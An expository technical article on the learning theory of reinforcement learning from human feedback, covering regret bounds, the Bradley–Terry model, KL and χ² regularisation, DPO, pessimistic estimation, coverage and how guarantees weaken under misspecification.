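# Regret bounds for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how they weaken when the model is misspecified

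## What regret measures when a policy is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's choices. People look at two outputs and pick the one they like better. From many such picks, an algorithm estimates what people value and adjusts the system to produce more of it. Developers use RLHF to turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers questions helpfully, and researchers have also applied it to robots and games. RLHF is appealing in large part because most people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write the ideal one.

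The main question in the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback is how much reward the learner loses while learning. A learner that knows people's values only through noisy choices will sometimes produce worse outputs than it could have. Regret is the total reward lost this way, and a regret bound is a proved upper limit on it. Every such proof relies on assumptions about what form the reward can take and how people choose between two outputs. Real data violate most of these assumptions to some degree, and how much the guarantee weakens depends on which assumption fails.

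### Prompts, outputs and labels

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on answers from several language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. This comparison gives one data point, which consists of a prompt x, two outputs, and a label that records which output won but not how much better it was or why.

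Most of the theory treats each prompt as a separate problem, with nothing carried over from one to the next. A prompt x is drawn from a fixed distribution, and a policy π (a rule for producing outputs) generates output y with probability π(y|x). A reward r(x, y) measures the output's quality, but nobody observes it directly. This setup is called a contextual bandit. The prompt is the context, and "bandit" refers to a slot machine, where a gambler learns about an arm only by pulling it. The value of a policy, J(π), is its expected reward over prompts and outputs.

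Some problems do not break up so neatly. In a tutoring conversation, what the tutor writes now affects what the student asks next. Theorists model this as an episodic decision process. An episode lasts H steps, and at each step the learner sees a state and takes an action, which influences the next state. People then compare two whole trajectories, and the reward of a trajectory is usually the sum of the rewards at its steps. With H = 1 the model reduces to the contextual bandit, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. The multi-step case is harder partly because the learner must find out which states it can reach at all. It cannot get around this by inventing trajectories for people to judge, at least in the version of Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, who allow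 comparisons only between trajectories that the learner has actually produced. (People may have no sensible opinion about two screens of random pixels.)

### Regret, suboptimality and sample complexity

Let π⋆ be the best policy under the true reward. The suboptimality of a policy is the expected reward it loses against π⋆:

SubOpt(π) = J(π⋆) − J(π).

It suits a learner that receives a fixed dataset, trains once and hands over one final policy. A learner that keeps collecting labels uses a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …, and its bad early policies count too. Regret adds up the losses:

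Regret(T) = SubOpt(π₁) + SubOpt(π₂) + … + SubOpt(π_T).

In a typical round, the learner generates two outputs for a prompt and receives one label. Some definitions therefore average the loss over both outputs, following work on dueling bandits, where the question of how to define regret for comparisons first arose.

Theorists care mostly about how regret grows with T. The table sets all hidden constants to 1, except that the linear learner loses 0.1 per round.

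| Growth of regret | Total after 1,000,000 rounds | Average loss per round | Rounds until the average falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (0.1 × T) | 100,000 | 0.1 | never |
| √T | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| log T | about 14 | 0.000014 | about 650 |

Linear regret means that the learner's average loss per round stays above zero however long it runs. When regret grows only as √T or log T, the average loss goes to zero, so the learner eventually finds policies about as good as the best one.

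An ordinary bandit with visible, noisy rewards shows where the two slower rates come from. Suppose one arm is worse than the best by a gap Δ. The learner needs about 1/Δ² pulls, times a logarithmic factor, to detect this, and each pull adds Δ to the regret, for a total of about (log T)/Δ. If Δ is a fixed number such as 0.2, regret is logarithmic. But the gap can be as small as 1/√T, too small to detect within T rounds. The learner may then pull the worse arm throughout, for a regret of T × 1/√T = √T. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove both kinds of bound for the same algorithm. The two bounds need not conflict, because a √T bound can cover every problem, however small its gaps, while a log T bound depends on some feature that makes the problem easier, such as a fixed gap.

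Regret also gives a guarantee for a single policy. If one of the learner's T policies is picked uniformly at random, its expected suboptimality is Regret(T)/T. For a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds, this expectation is 0.001, so by Markov's inequality the policy's suboptimality is at most 0.01 with probability at least 90%.

Sample complexity is the number of samples needed to bring suboptimality below a target ε. A √T regret bound gives a sample complexity of about 1/ε², so halving the target quadruples the number of samples. A log T bound gives about 1/ε, up to logarithms. Papers differ in what they count as a sample. Wang and colleagues count interactions with the environment separately from questions put to people, because an interaction may use almost no resources, while a question takes a person's time.

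### The Bradley–Terry model

None of this can start until something connects the labels to the reward. Almost all of the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. Under this model people prefer output a to output b with probability

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The link function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. In the Bradley–Terry model it is the logistic function, so people choose the better output 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1, but only 52.5% of the time when the gap is 0.1. Separating 52.5% from 50% by two standard errors takes about 1,600 labels on the same pair, whereas 73% takes about 20. Reducing the gap tenfold therefore requires about 80 times as many labels, close to the hundredfold increase implied by the 1/ε² in the sample complexity.

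The standard way to fit the model is maximum likelihood: among the reward functions in some class, choose the one that makes the observed labels most probable. Writing y⁺ for the winner and y⁻ for the loser of each comparison, that means minimising

−Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If the reward is linear, meaning r(x, y) = ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ for some list of features φ, the problem is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences.

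Only differences in reward appear in the formula, so only differences can be learned. Rewards of 2 and 1 produce exactly the same labels as rewards of 102 and 101. The shift can even vary from prompt to prompt, since people compare outputs for the same prompt. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer doesn't change which answer is best, but it matters for algorithms that use the overall level of the estimated reward, for instance to decide which reward function is the most optimistic. Such algorithms need a fixed reference point, and Chen, Chi and colleagues describe a remedy that subtracts the average reward of a chosen policy.

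The learner can infer the scale of the reward, though not its level, but only because it assumes that it knows the link. Suppose that people always picked the output with the higher reward, however small the difference. Their labels would reveal the order of three outcomes, good, middling and bad, but not how far apart their rewards are. If one action always led to the middling outcome and another led to the good or the bad one with equal chance, the better action would depend on those distances, so no number of labels could identify it. People's mistakes provide the missing information, because people make more of them when the gap in reward is small. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify when the link has no lower bound on its slope, as in this example, and also when the link is unknown.

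### Why a flat link is expensive

The logistic function's slope is positive everywhere but tiny at large differences. At a difference of z, the slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and its reciprocal is 2 + e^z + e^−z.

| Reward gap | How often people choose the better output | Inverse slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 73% | 5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 |

The learner estimates a win rate from the labels and must invert the link function to recover a reward. This divides any small error in the win rate by the link's slope. An error of a tenth of a percentage point produces an error of 0.004 in reward when the two outputs have equal rewards, and 0.15 when their rewards differ by 5.

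Let κ denote the largest inverse slope over all the gaps that can occur. Many bounds contain κ as a factor, and it grows exponentially with the range of the reward. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) gives κ as 22,028 for rewards between −5 and 5, where the largest gap is 10. At that range, a regret bound of κ√T allows a loss of 22 million after a million rounds, although a learner that chose the worst output every time could lose only 10 million. The bound is true but uninformative until about round 4.9 million. κ has a larger effect on sample sizes. If the error of an estimate is proportional to κ/√n for n comparisons, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows as κ², so raising κ from 4 to 150 multiplies it by about 1,400.

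(The range that matters is the range of differences, which is easy to get wrong by a factor of two. Zhu and colleagues consider rewards of size at most LB and put LB in the exponent in their lemma for pairs but 2LB in a theorem for longer rankings. Two such rewards can differ by 2LB, so the larger exponent is the safe reading.)

This difficulty is only partly an artefact of the proofs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace it to the choice of which outputs to compare. If two good answers have rewards 8 and 7 and a poor one has reward 0, the good answers beat the poor one 99.97% and 99.91% of the time. Telling the good answers apart through those win rates takes around 15,000 labels for each, while comparing them directly takes about 20 labels in all. Large reward gaps are common in practice, for instance on questions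 with a single correct answer. A learner that can choose its pairs can avoid the problem by comparing nearly equal outputs, where the inverse slope is close to 4, but this option isn't available with a fixed dataset. Long episodes make the problem worse because rewards add up. With ten steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by 10.

The flat link also affects what a regret figure means. Kayal and colleagues measure regret in win probability, as the average probability that the best output would beat each of the two the learner chose, minus one half. An output whose reward is 10 below the best has a regret of just under 0.5 per round on this scale, compared with 10 when regret is measured in reward. The two kinds of regret agree up to constants, but those constants depend on the link, so figures from the two kinds of paper can't be compared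 without converting them.

### From comparisons to a policy

The classic pipeline starts from a reference policy π_ref, normally a language model already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The first of its two stages fits a reward model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. The second uses reinforcement learning to adjust the policy to score well on that reward model.

Simply maximising the learned reward tends to go wrong. As Liu and colleagues explain, the policy can drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

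J_η(π) = expected reward of π − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are the same. A large η means a weak penalty. (Many papers write the coefficient 1/η as β.)

This KL-regularised objective has an exact solution. Define the tilted policy

π_η(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(η r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r and substituting the result into the objective gives

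J_η(π) = (1/η) · E[log Z(x)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_η).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and vanishes only at π = π_η, so the tilted policy is best. It multiplies the reference policy's probability of each output by an exponential of that output's reward. If the reference policy produces two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the tilted policy produces the better one 73% of the time with η = 1 and 99.3% of the time with η = 5. An answer that the reference policy never produces keeps probability zero, whatever its reward.

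KL regret is regret on this objective, measured against π_η instead of π⋆. By the identity above, each round adds exactly (1/η) · KL(π_t ‖ π_η). A small KL regret does not imply a small ordinary regret. In the example with η = 1, a learner that uses the tilted policy from the first round has zero KL regret, but it produces the worse answer 27% of the time and loses about 270,000 in reward over a million rounds. Guarantees of log T for KL regret therefore compare the learner with a less demanding standard than π⋆.

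Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. Turned around, the formula for the tilted policy gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = (1/η) · log[π_η(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + (1/η) · log Z(x).

Z(x) would be hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible output. But it is the same for both outputs in a comparison, so it cancels from the difference, just as any shift that depends only on the prompt does. Substituting into the likelihood leaves a loss on the policy alone:

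−Σ log σ( (1/η) · log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − (1/η) · log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

Minimising it raises the probability of winning outputs relative to losing ones, with the reference policy as the baseline.

### Realizability, coverage and eluder dimension

Realizability is the assumption that the true reward function is in the class the learner searches. Suppose every prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, with true rewards 0, 1 and 0, and the learner considers only rewards that are straight-line functions of length. No line is highest in the middle, so the fitted reward never singles out the best answer, however many labels the learner gets. A learner that settles on the short answer loses 1 on every later prompt, so its regret grows linearly. The misspecification level ζ is the largest error, over all prompts and outputs, of the best reward function in the class. Here the best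 line is flat at 0.5 and errs by 0.5 on each answer, so ζ is 0.5. Adding the square of length as a feature reduces ζ to zero and restores realizability.

Even under realizability, the data may provide no information about the outputs that matter. Coverage describes how well the data represent those outputs. The crudest measure, in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), is the largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) of an output's probability under a policy π to its probability μ in the data. If a policy produces some answer half the time, the ratio for that answer is 50 when the data contain it 1% of the time and infinite when they never contain it. Global coverage requires the largest ratio to be bounded for every policy the learner might consider. A milder condition requires this only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference policy.

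Ratios can be too strict a measure of coverage when outputs share features. Under a linear reward, people's choices among some outputs give information about others, so Zhu and colleagues measure coverage by whether the observed feature differences span the direction in which the best policy lies. The comparisons must also connect the outputs. If the data compare A with B and C with D, but never across the two pairs, no number of labels will show whether A is better than C.

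A learner with a fixed dataset cannot improve poor coverage, so it benefits from pessimism, which means scoring uncertain outputs low and avoiding them. If the learner can request more labels, optimism works better, because scoring uncertain outputs high leads it to try them, and the new labels then correct any scores that were wrong.

The eluder dimension d measures how long optimism can go on producing surprises. For a threshold ε, an output is a possible surprise if two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier outputs, with squared differences that sum to at most ε², but differ by at least ε on this one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every output is a possible surprise at the same threshold, which must be no smaller than the target accuracy. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) describes it as controlling how long uncertainty can persist.

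For rewards that are straight lines in length, the eluder dimension is small, though not exactly 2. The exact rewards of two answers would fix the whole line, but the definition tolerates small differences on earlier outputs, and these can become larger on later ones. If the three lengths are evenly spaced, two lines that agree on the short answer and differ by ε on the medium one differ by 2ε on the long one, so the long answer's reward can still be unexpected. For linear rewards with d features, the eluder dimension is of order d, up to a logarithmic factor, and for N outputs with unrelated rewards it is of order N. A small class can still have a large eluder dimension. Suppose exactly one of N outputs has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. There are only N such functions, but the learner may have to try nearly every output before it finds the one with reward 1.

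The eluder dimension is poorly suited to neural networks. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), it is exponential even for a single ReLU neuron, the basic unit of many networks, although a different algorithm does better on that class. Theorists mostly avoid the problem by treating the network's features as fixed and learning a linear reward on top of them, though developers usually train the features too. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 such features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, so d is in the thousands even with this simplification.

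### How the model can fail

Misspecification means that the learner's assumptions about reward, choice or labels are wrong in a way that more data of the same kind would not fix. A gap in coverage alone is not misspecification, because the assumptions may all be true and comparisons of other outputs would close the gap. Researchers have focused mostly on six kinds of misspecification.

- The reward class is too small, like the straight lines above, and according to *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) the error adds a term to KL regret that grows in proportion to T.
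- The policy class is too small for DPO, which then, as *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows, settles on an approximation that depends on how often each pair occurs in the data.
- A reward model predicts labels well on average but overrates a few unusual outputs, and optimisation pushes the policy towards exactly those.
- People do not choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes: if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as in rock–paper–scissors, no set of rewards can reproduce their choices, a limit that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*.
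- The labels lean consistently towards something other than quality, such as length or a confident tone, so that a bigger dataset only measures the bias more precisely.
- The people giving labels disagree with one another, and since each may supply as little as one unsigned comparison, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) sees no hope of sorting them into groups and estimating a reward for each.

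## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Developers often train on a fixed set of comparisons. The obvious method is to fit a reward by maximum likelihood and then choose the policy that scores highest on it, called the greedy policy. Zhu and colleagues proved that the fitted reward is accurate in one precise sense, but that the greedy policy can still fail however many comparisons are collected.

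### What the fitted reward gets right

Their analysis assumes that the reward is linear, r(x, y) = ⟨θ⋆, φ(x, y)⟩, in d known features, that features and weights are bounded (the weights by B), and that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes. Let z_i be the difference between the features of the two outputs in comparison i, and let Σ be the average of the matrices z_i z_iᵀ over all n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies

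‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ ρ_n, where ρ_n = C · √(κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + λB²).

Here C is a universal constant, κ is the largest inverse slope of the link, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. If λ shrinks like 1/n, the bound is of order √(d/n).

The proof compares the slope of the loss at θ⋆ with its curvature. The slope is an average of n independent label errors with mean zero, so its size is about √(d/n). The curvature is at least 1/κ in every direction the data cover. Because the loss is nearly flat at θ⋆ and curves upwards at that rate, its minimum must lie within about κ√(d/n) of θ⋆.

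Leaving λ aside, the squared norm of an error v in the bound is the average of ⟨v, z_i⟩² over the dataset. The bound therefore limits the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gaps on the pairs that people compared. It guarantees little about pairs that are rare or absent. A pair that occurs once among n comparisons has weight 1/n in the average, so the bound allows a squared error on it as large as κ²d, up to constants, however large n is.

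### Why the greedy policy can fail at every n

Zhu and colleagues build a counterexample from this gap, with one prompt and four outputs. The true weights on the two features in the table are −1 and 0.1. (A third feature is zero for all four outputs and serves only to make the weights sum to zero.)

| Output | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1, all against output 2 |
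| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | n − 1 against output 1, one against output 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | one, against output 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

Only one comparison, between outputs 2 and 3, carries information about the first weight. Output 2 is worse by 1, so it wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted first weight is positive, outputs 1 and 2 score higher than outputs 3 and 4, and the greedy policy picks output 1 or 2. Its true reward is then at least 1 below that of output 4. The other n − 1 labels don't correct the mistake, because they depend only on the second weight.

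The theorem shows that the expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every n > 1. This bound is conservative because the proof halves the 27% to allow for an unlucky run of labels on the common pair, a step justified only for n above 500. For large n, the expected suboptimality is close to 0.27. In the paper's simulations, with 10 to 500 comparisons, the error in the data-dependent norm fell as expected, but the greedy policy remained poor.

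The data contain plenty of evidence that output 4 beats output 3, even though the best output never appears in them. Outputs 4 and 3 differ only in the second feature, and so do outputs 1 and 2, which people compared n − 1 times. A learner that distrusted the first weight could use this evidence, so the best output's absence from the data is not why the greedy policy fails.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

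The remedy is to score each policy by the worst reward still consistent with the data. These rewards are given by a confidence set of every θ within ρ_n of θ̂ in the norm above. By the error bound, this set contains θ⋆ with probability at least 1 − δ.

Next, write φ(π) for the expected features of policy π, and choose a reference vector v in the same feature space. The lower-bound value of π is its smallest value over the confidence set:

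Ĵ(π) = ⟨θ̂, φ(π) − v⟩ − ρ_n · u(π), where u(π) = ‖φ(π) − v‖ in the norm of (Σ + λI)⁻¹.

The uncertainty u(π) is large when the features of π point in a direction that few comparisons cover. The algorithm returns the policy π̂ with the highest Ĵ.

To get from here to a guarantee, measure J relative to v as well and split the suboptimality into three differences:

SubOpt(π̂) = [J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

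The middle difference is at most zero because π̂ maximises Ĵ. The last is at most zero because Ĵ is a minimum over a set that contains θ⋆. What remains is the gap between the true value of π⋆ and its lower bound, which is at most twice the penalty:

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ 2ρ_n · u(π⋆).

When u(π⋆) stays bounded, this is of order κ√(d/n). Besides the assumptions behind the error bound, the theorem needs only that the learner knows the distribution of prompts. (If someone has corrupted part of the labels, θ⋆ may lie outside the confidence set, and the argument breaks at the last difference.)

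In the four-output example, if v is the feature vector of output 3, which is zero, then output 3 scores exactly 0. Whenever the confidence set contains the true weights, outputs 1 and 2 score no more than their true rewards, −0.9 and −1, even if the one label on the first weight was misleading. The learner therefore picks output 3 at first and switches to output 4 once the comparisons of outputs 1 and 2 have established that the second weight is positive, so it never loses more than 0.1.

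The reference vector v is needed because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. Suppose two outputs have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first weight does not affect which output is better, and comparisons between them cannot determine it. With v = 0, the uncertainty of both outputs therefore grows without limit as λ goes to zero. With v = (1, 0), the uncertainty of the first output is at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

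They also prove that no algorithm can improve the rate's dependence on n and d. For d > 6 and enough data, every algorithm loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem with u(π⋆) ≤ Λ. The lower bound doesn't contain κ, so it leaves open whether the exponential factor is unavoidable for a learner with fixed data when rewards span a wide range.

Rankings of K outputs fit the same framework. The developers of InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treated them as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues show that this gives the same kind of guarantee, although fitting the whole ranking at once uses the labels more efficiently when n is large.

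### Coverage of one policy or of all

The pessimistic bound depends only on the uncertainty of π⋆. A similar analysis of the greedy policy must include the uncertainty of the policy that maximises the fitted reward. That policy isn't known in advance, so the guarantee must assume that the data cover every policy in the class. In the four-output example, the uncertainty of output 2 is about √n, which cancels the 1/√n in ρ_n and leaves a constant loss.

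Theorists call the weaker requirement single-policy coverage and the stronger one all-policy coverage. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, consider data in which the reference policy generates both outputs of each pair, and measure the coverage of a policy π by

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

This is the probability ratio averaged over π's own outputs, so C(π) is 2 if π always gives an answer that the reference policy gives half the time. The bound in an all-policy guarantee contains the largest C(π) in the class. For language models this can be extremely large, since the class includes policies that always give an answer the reference policy very rarely gives.

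A single-policy guarantee holds against any comparison policy, not just the best one. If the ideal answer is too rare in the data, the bound against the policy that gives it is too loose to be useful, but the learner still matches the best policy that the data do cover. This is about the strongest guarantee possible without new labels.

### Beyond linear rewards

In 2023 Zhan and colleagues extended the pessimistic approach to general classes of reward functions. Their confidence set contains every function in the class whose likelihood is close to the maximum, and the algorithm picks the policy that does best against the worst function in the set. In place of u(π), they measure how much larger an error can be on the comparison policy than on the data. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use the same idea in the form

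C_R(π) = the largest value, over r in the class, of E[e_r(x, y, y′)] / √(E_data[e_r²]).

Here e_r is the true reward gap between two outputs minus the gap under r. In the numerator, y comes from π and y′ from a baseline policy, while in the denominator both outputs come from the data. The coefficient depends only on errors that some function in the class can make, so it can be finite even when probability ratios are infinite. Output 4 in the example above never appears in the data, so its ratio is infinite, but its coefficient against output 3 is about 1.

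The drawback is that nobody knows how to search such a set efficiently for the worst reward function when the functions are large neural networks. *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) replaces the hard boundary of the set with a penalty for moving away from the maximum-likelihood fits. Subject to this penalty, the learner looks for the reward function and transition model that make its current policy look worst relative to a reference, then improves the policy against them. It repeats these two steps T times.

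Their theorem covers episodes of H steps in which the learner must also estimate the dynamics. It assumes that the classes contain the true reward and the true dynamics, that the total reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and R_max, and that the data cover the comparison policy. The bound has an optimisation error of order 1/√T and two statistical errors of order 1/√n, one for the reward and one for the dynamics.

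The error term for the dynamics contains a factor M_P, which compares the error of the learned dynamics under the algorithm's own intermediate policies with their error on the data. If one of those policies reaches states that the data barely cover, M_P can be large even though the data cover the comparison policy well. The guarantee is thus weaker than single-policy coverage alone would suggest.

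### Why a KL penalty is too weak

Developers already use a KL penalty to discourage policies from leaving the region covered by the data. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a theoretical reason for such penalties. Huang and colleagues agree about the purpose but show that the KL penalty does not achieve it.

Their example has one prompt and four answers. The reference policy gives a "safe" answer with probability 1/2, each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n), and a poor answer the rest of the time. The safe answer has reward 1/2 and the poor one has reward 0. One rare answer has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. The learner considers only two reward functions, which differ in which rare answer has reward 1.

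For large n, the probability that neither rare answer appears in any of the n comparisons is about 13%. The two reward functions then fit the labels equally well. Suppose the learner picks the wrong one, which happens half the time if it chooses at random. It cannot identify the good rare answer, but it could still give the safe one, for which C(π) is only 2.

Under the wrong reward function, the tilted policy gives the safe answer a weight of ½e^(η/2) and the bad rare answer a weight of e^η/(2n). The bad answer becomes more likely than the safe one when η exceeds 2 log n. For n = 1,000, this threshold is about 13.8, and at η = 20 the policy gives the bad answer 96% of the time.

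A stronger penalty, with η below 2 log n, avoids this failure but keeps the policy too close to the reference policy when the reward function is right. Huang and colleagues show this by adding a second prompt, on which the safe answer has a small positive reward and the other answers have none. The penalised policy still gives the other answers too often and loses an amount of order 1/log n. No choice of η does better than that on both prompts together. A loss of 1/log n shrinks so slowly that a learner with 1,000 comparisons would need a million to halve it.

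### Penalising the χ² divergence

The KL penalty fails because it grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the harm from an error in the reward model can grow much faster. Let e be the error of the reward model on an output. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π|e| = E_ref[(π/π_ref) · |e|] ≤ √C(π) · √(E_ref[e²]).

Training on data from the reference policy keeps the last factor small, and C(π) determines how much of that accuracy carries over to π. The χ² divergence of π from the reference policy is (C(π) − 1)/2, so penalizing this divergence directly penalizes C(π). For n = 1,000, a policy that always gives the rare bad answer has a KL divergence of only 7.6 from the reference policy, but its C(π) is 2,000.

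Huang and colleagues penalise the sum of the two divergences. The χ² part provides the pessimism, and the KL part keeps every probability positive, which is necessary for writing the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does. Let π be the best policy under this objective and let q = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The reward then equals (1/η)(q + log q), up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Their method, χ² preference optimisation, is therefore DPO with q + log q in place of log q, apart from a clipping step that limits the implied reward gaps. In the example above, with n = 1,000 and η = 20, the penalised policy gives the bad answer 0.5% of the time and the safe one 99.4% of the time, even with the wrong reward function.

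The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry labels, rewards between 0 and R_max, and a policy class Π that contains the best policy under the mixed penalty. (A class that lacks the policy its method aims for causes separate trouble, for DPO in particular.) It also assumes that the reward gaps implied by any policy in Π are at most V_max. With high probability, for every comparison policy π at once and up to constants,

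J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ A√(C(π)/n) + C(π)/η + ηA²/n, where A = V_max · e^(2R_max) · √log(|Π|/δ).

The second term is the regret from staying near the reference policy, and it falls as η grows. The third is the regret from trusting an inaccurate reward, and it rises with η. The best η makes both equal to the first term, which leaves A√(C(π)/n). That choice depends on C(π), which is usually unknown. Setting η in proportion to √n without using C(π) gives AC(π)/√n, which is worse by a factor of √C(π). The factor e^(2R_max) again comes from the flat link.

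Huang and colleagues also tried the method on a standard task, summarising online posts. The table shows how often the trained models' summaries won.

| η | Passes over the data | χ² preference optimisation | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 20 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 200 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 200 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference in the first row, which uses the usual setting for DPO, is within the noise. The new method's advantage is that it tolerates weak penalties and long training, where DPO collapses. This fits the theory, but a developer who tunes DPO carefully may gain little from the new method on this task.

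### A supervised loss as regulariser

Liu and colleagues reach pessimism by another route, which ends in a very simple change to DPO. They start from the objective

max over π, min over r of { w · (E[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L(r) }.

Here y comes from π, y′ comes from a baseline policy, w is a weight, and L(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the labels under r. For each policy, the inner minimisation finds a reward function that gives the policy a low reward relative to the baseline without fitting the labels much worse. An output that scores well only because nobody has compared it therefore loses its high score.

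In this form the objective is impractical for a language model. Suppose, however, that one may swap the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed r the best policy is then the tilted policy π_r. Writing r in terms of π_r, as in DPO, turns the bracket into −(1/η) · E[log π_r(y′|x)] plus a constant. What is left to minimise is

DPO loss + (w/η) · E[−log π(y′|x)].

The added term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline's answers. Liu and colleagues use the preferred answers in the dataset as the baseline, so the model learns to imitate those answers as well as to rank them above the rejected ones.

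In a small example, the answers *a*, *b* and *c* have rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain a single comparison, in which *a* beat *b*. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of *b* and *a*, so a policy that never gives *b* minimises it, even if it splits its answers evenly between *a* and *c*, the worst answer. The supervised loss rules out this policy because it is smallest when the policy always gives *a*.

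The theorem for the max–min version assumes that the reward class contains the true reward, that rewards lie between 0 and R, and that C_R(π) is finite for the comparison policy. With w and 1/η both of order 1/√n, the loss against π is at most of order

[(1 + e^R)² · (C_R(π)² + 1) + KL(π ‖ π_ref)] / √n,

times a factor for the complexity of the class. If the reference policy generates the data and also serves as the baseline, C_R(π)² is at most C(π), so the dependence on coverage resembles that of χ² preference optimisation without tuning.

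This theorem carries over to the practical version only if the swap is valid. Liu and colleagues prove that the swap is valid when the reward class is compact and satisfies a convexity-type condition. The condition is that, for any mixture of two reward functions, the class contains a third that does at least as well on the objective, whatever the policy. Closed and bounded linear classes qualify. Classes of neural networks generally aren't convex, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can then fail. In their example with the rare answers, the two reward functions lead to two tilted policies that assign the same probability to every answer in the data. Any supervised loss on those answers is therefore the same for both policies, so the learner may end up with the bad one. The max–min version can choose the safe answer because it isn't limited to those two policies. The supervised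 loss therefore has a full single-policy guarantee for convex reward classes, but for neural networks the evidence for it is experimental. Liu and colleagues report better results than with DPO alone on two 7-billion-parameter models.

### Refinements from 2026

Several recent results keep the 1/√n rate but change what it depends on. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, analyse policy training through algorithmic stability, which measures how much the learned policy's performance on any prompt can change when one training prompt is replaced. They assume that rewards are linear and that the features of every output lie in the space spanned by the training prompts, up to a remainder of order 1/n (a form of feature coverage). Under these conditions, the suboptimality on the KL-regularised objective is of order 1/√n. The bound has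 no explicit factor of the feature dimension d, but its constant depends on how evenly the data cover that space, so it may still depend on d. Other analyses of the same objective reach a rate of about 1/n.

Here n is the number of prompts, and the learner sees the true reward of every output, so the bound leaves out the error from learning a reward from comparisons. It does include optimisation error. Plain gradient ascent needs about n² steps to reach the 1/√n rate, and stochastic gradient ascent needs about n⁴, or a trillion steps for 1,000 prompts. Training runs are far shorter, so the stochastic bound can't explain why they work.

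*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the error in the reward itself. Earlier bounds for general function classes contain quantities that a developer cannot compute, such as the complexity of a neural network class or the unknown best parameters. Chen and colleagues avoid both by approximating the reward model as linear around its learned parameters. They also derive an algorithm for fixed data that confines the parameters to the region determined by the dataset, a form of pessimism similar to the confidence sets above.

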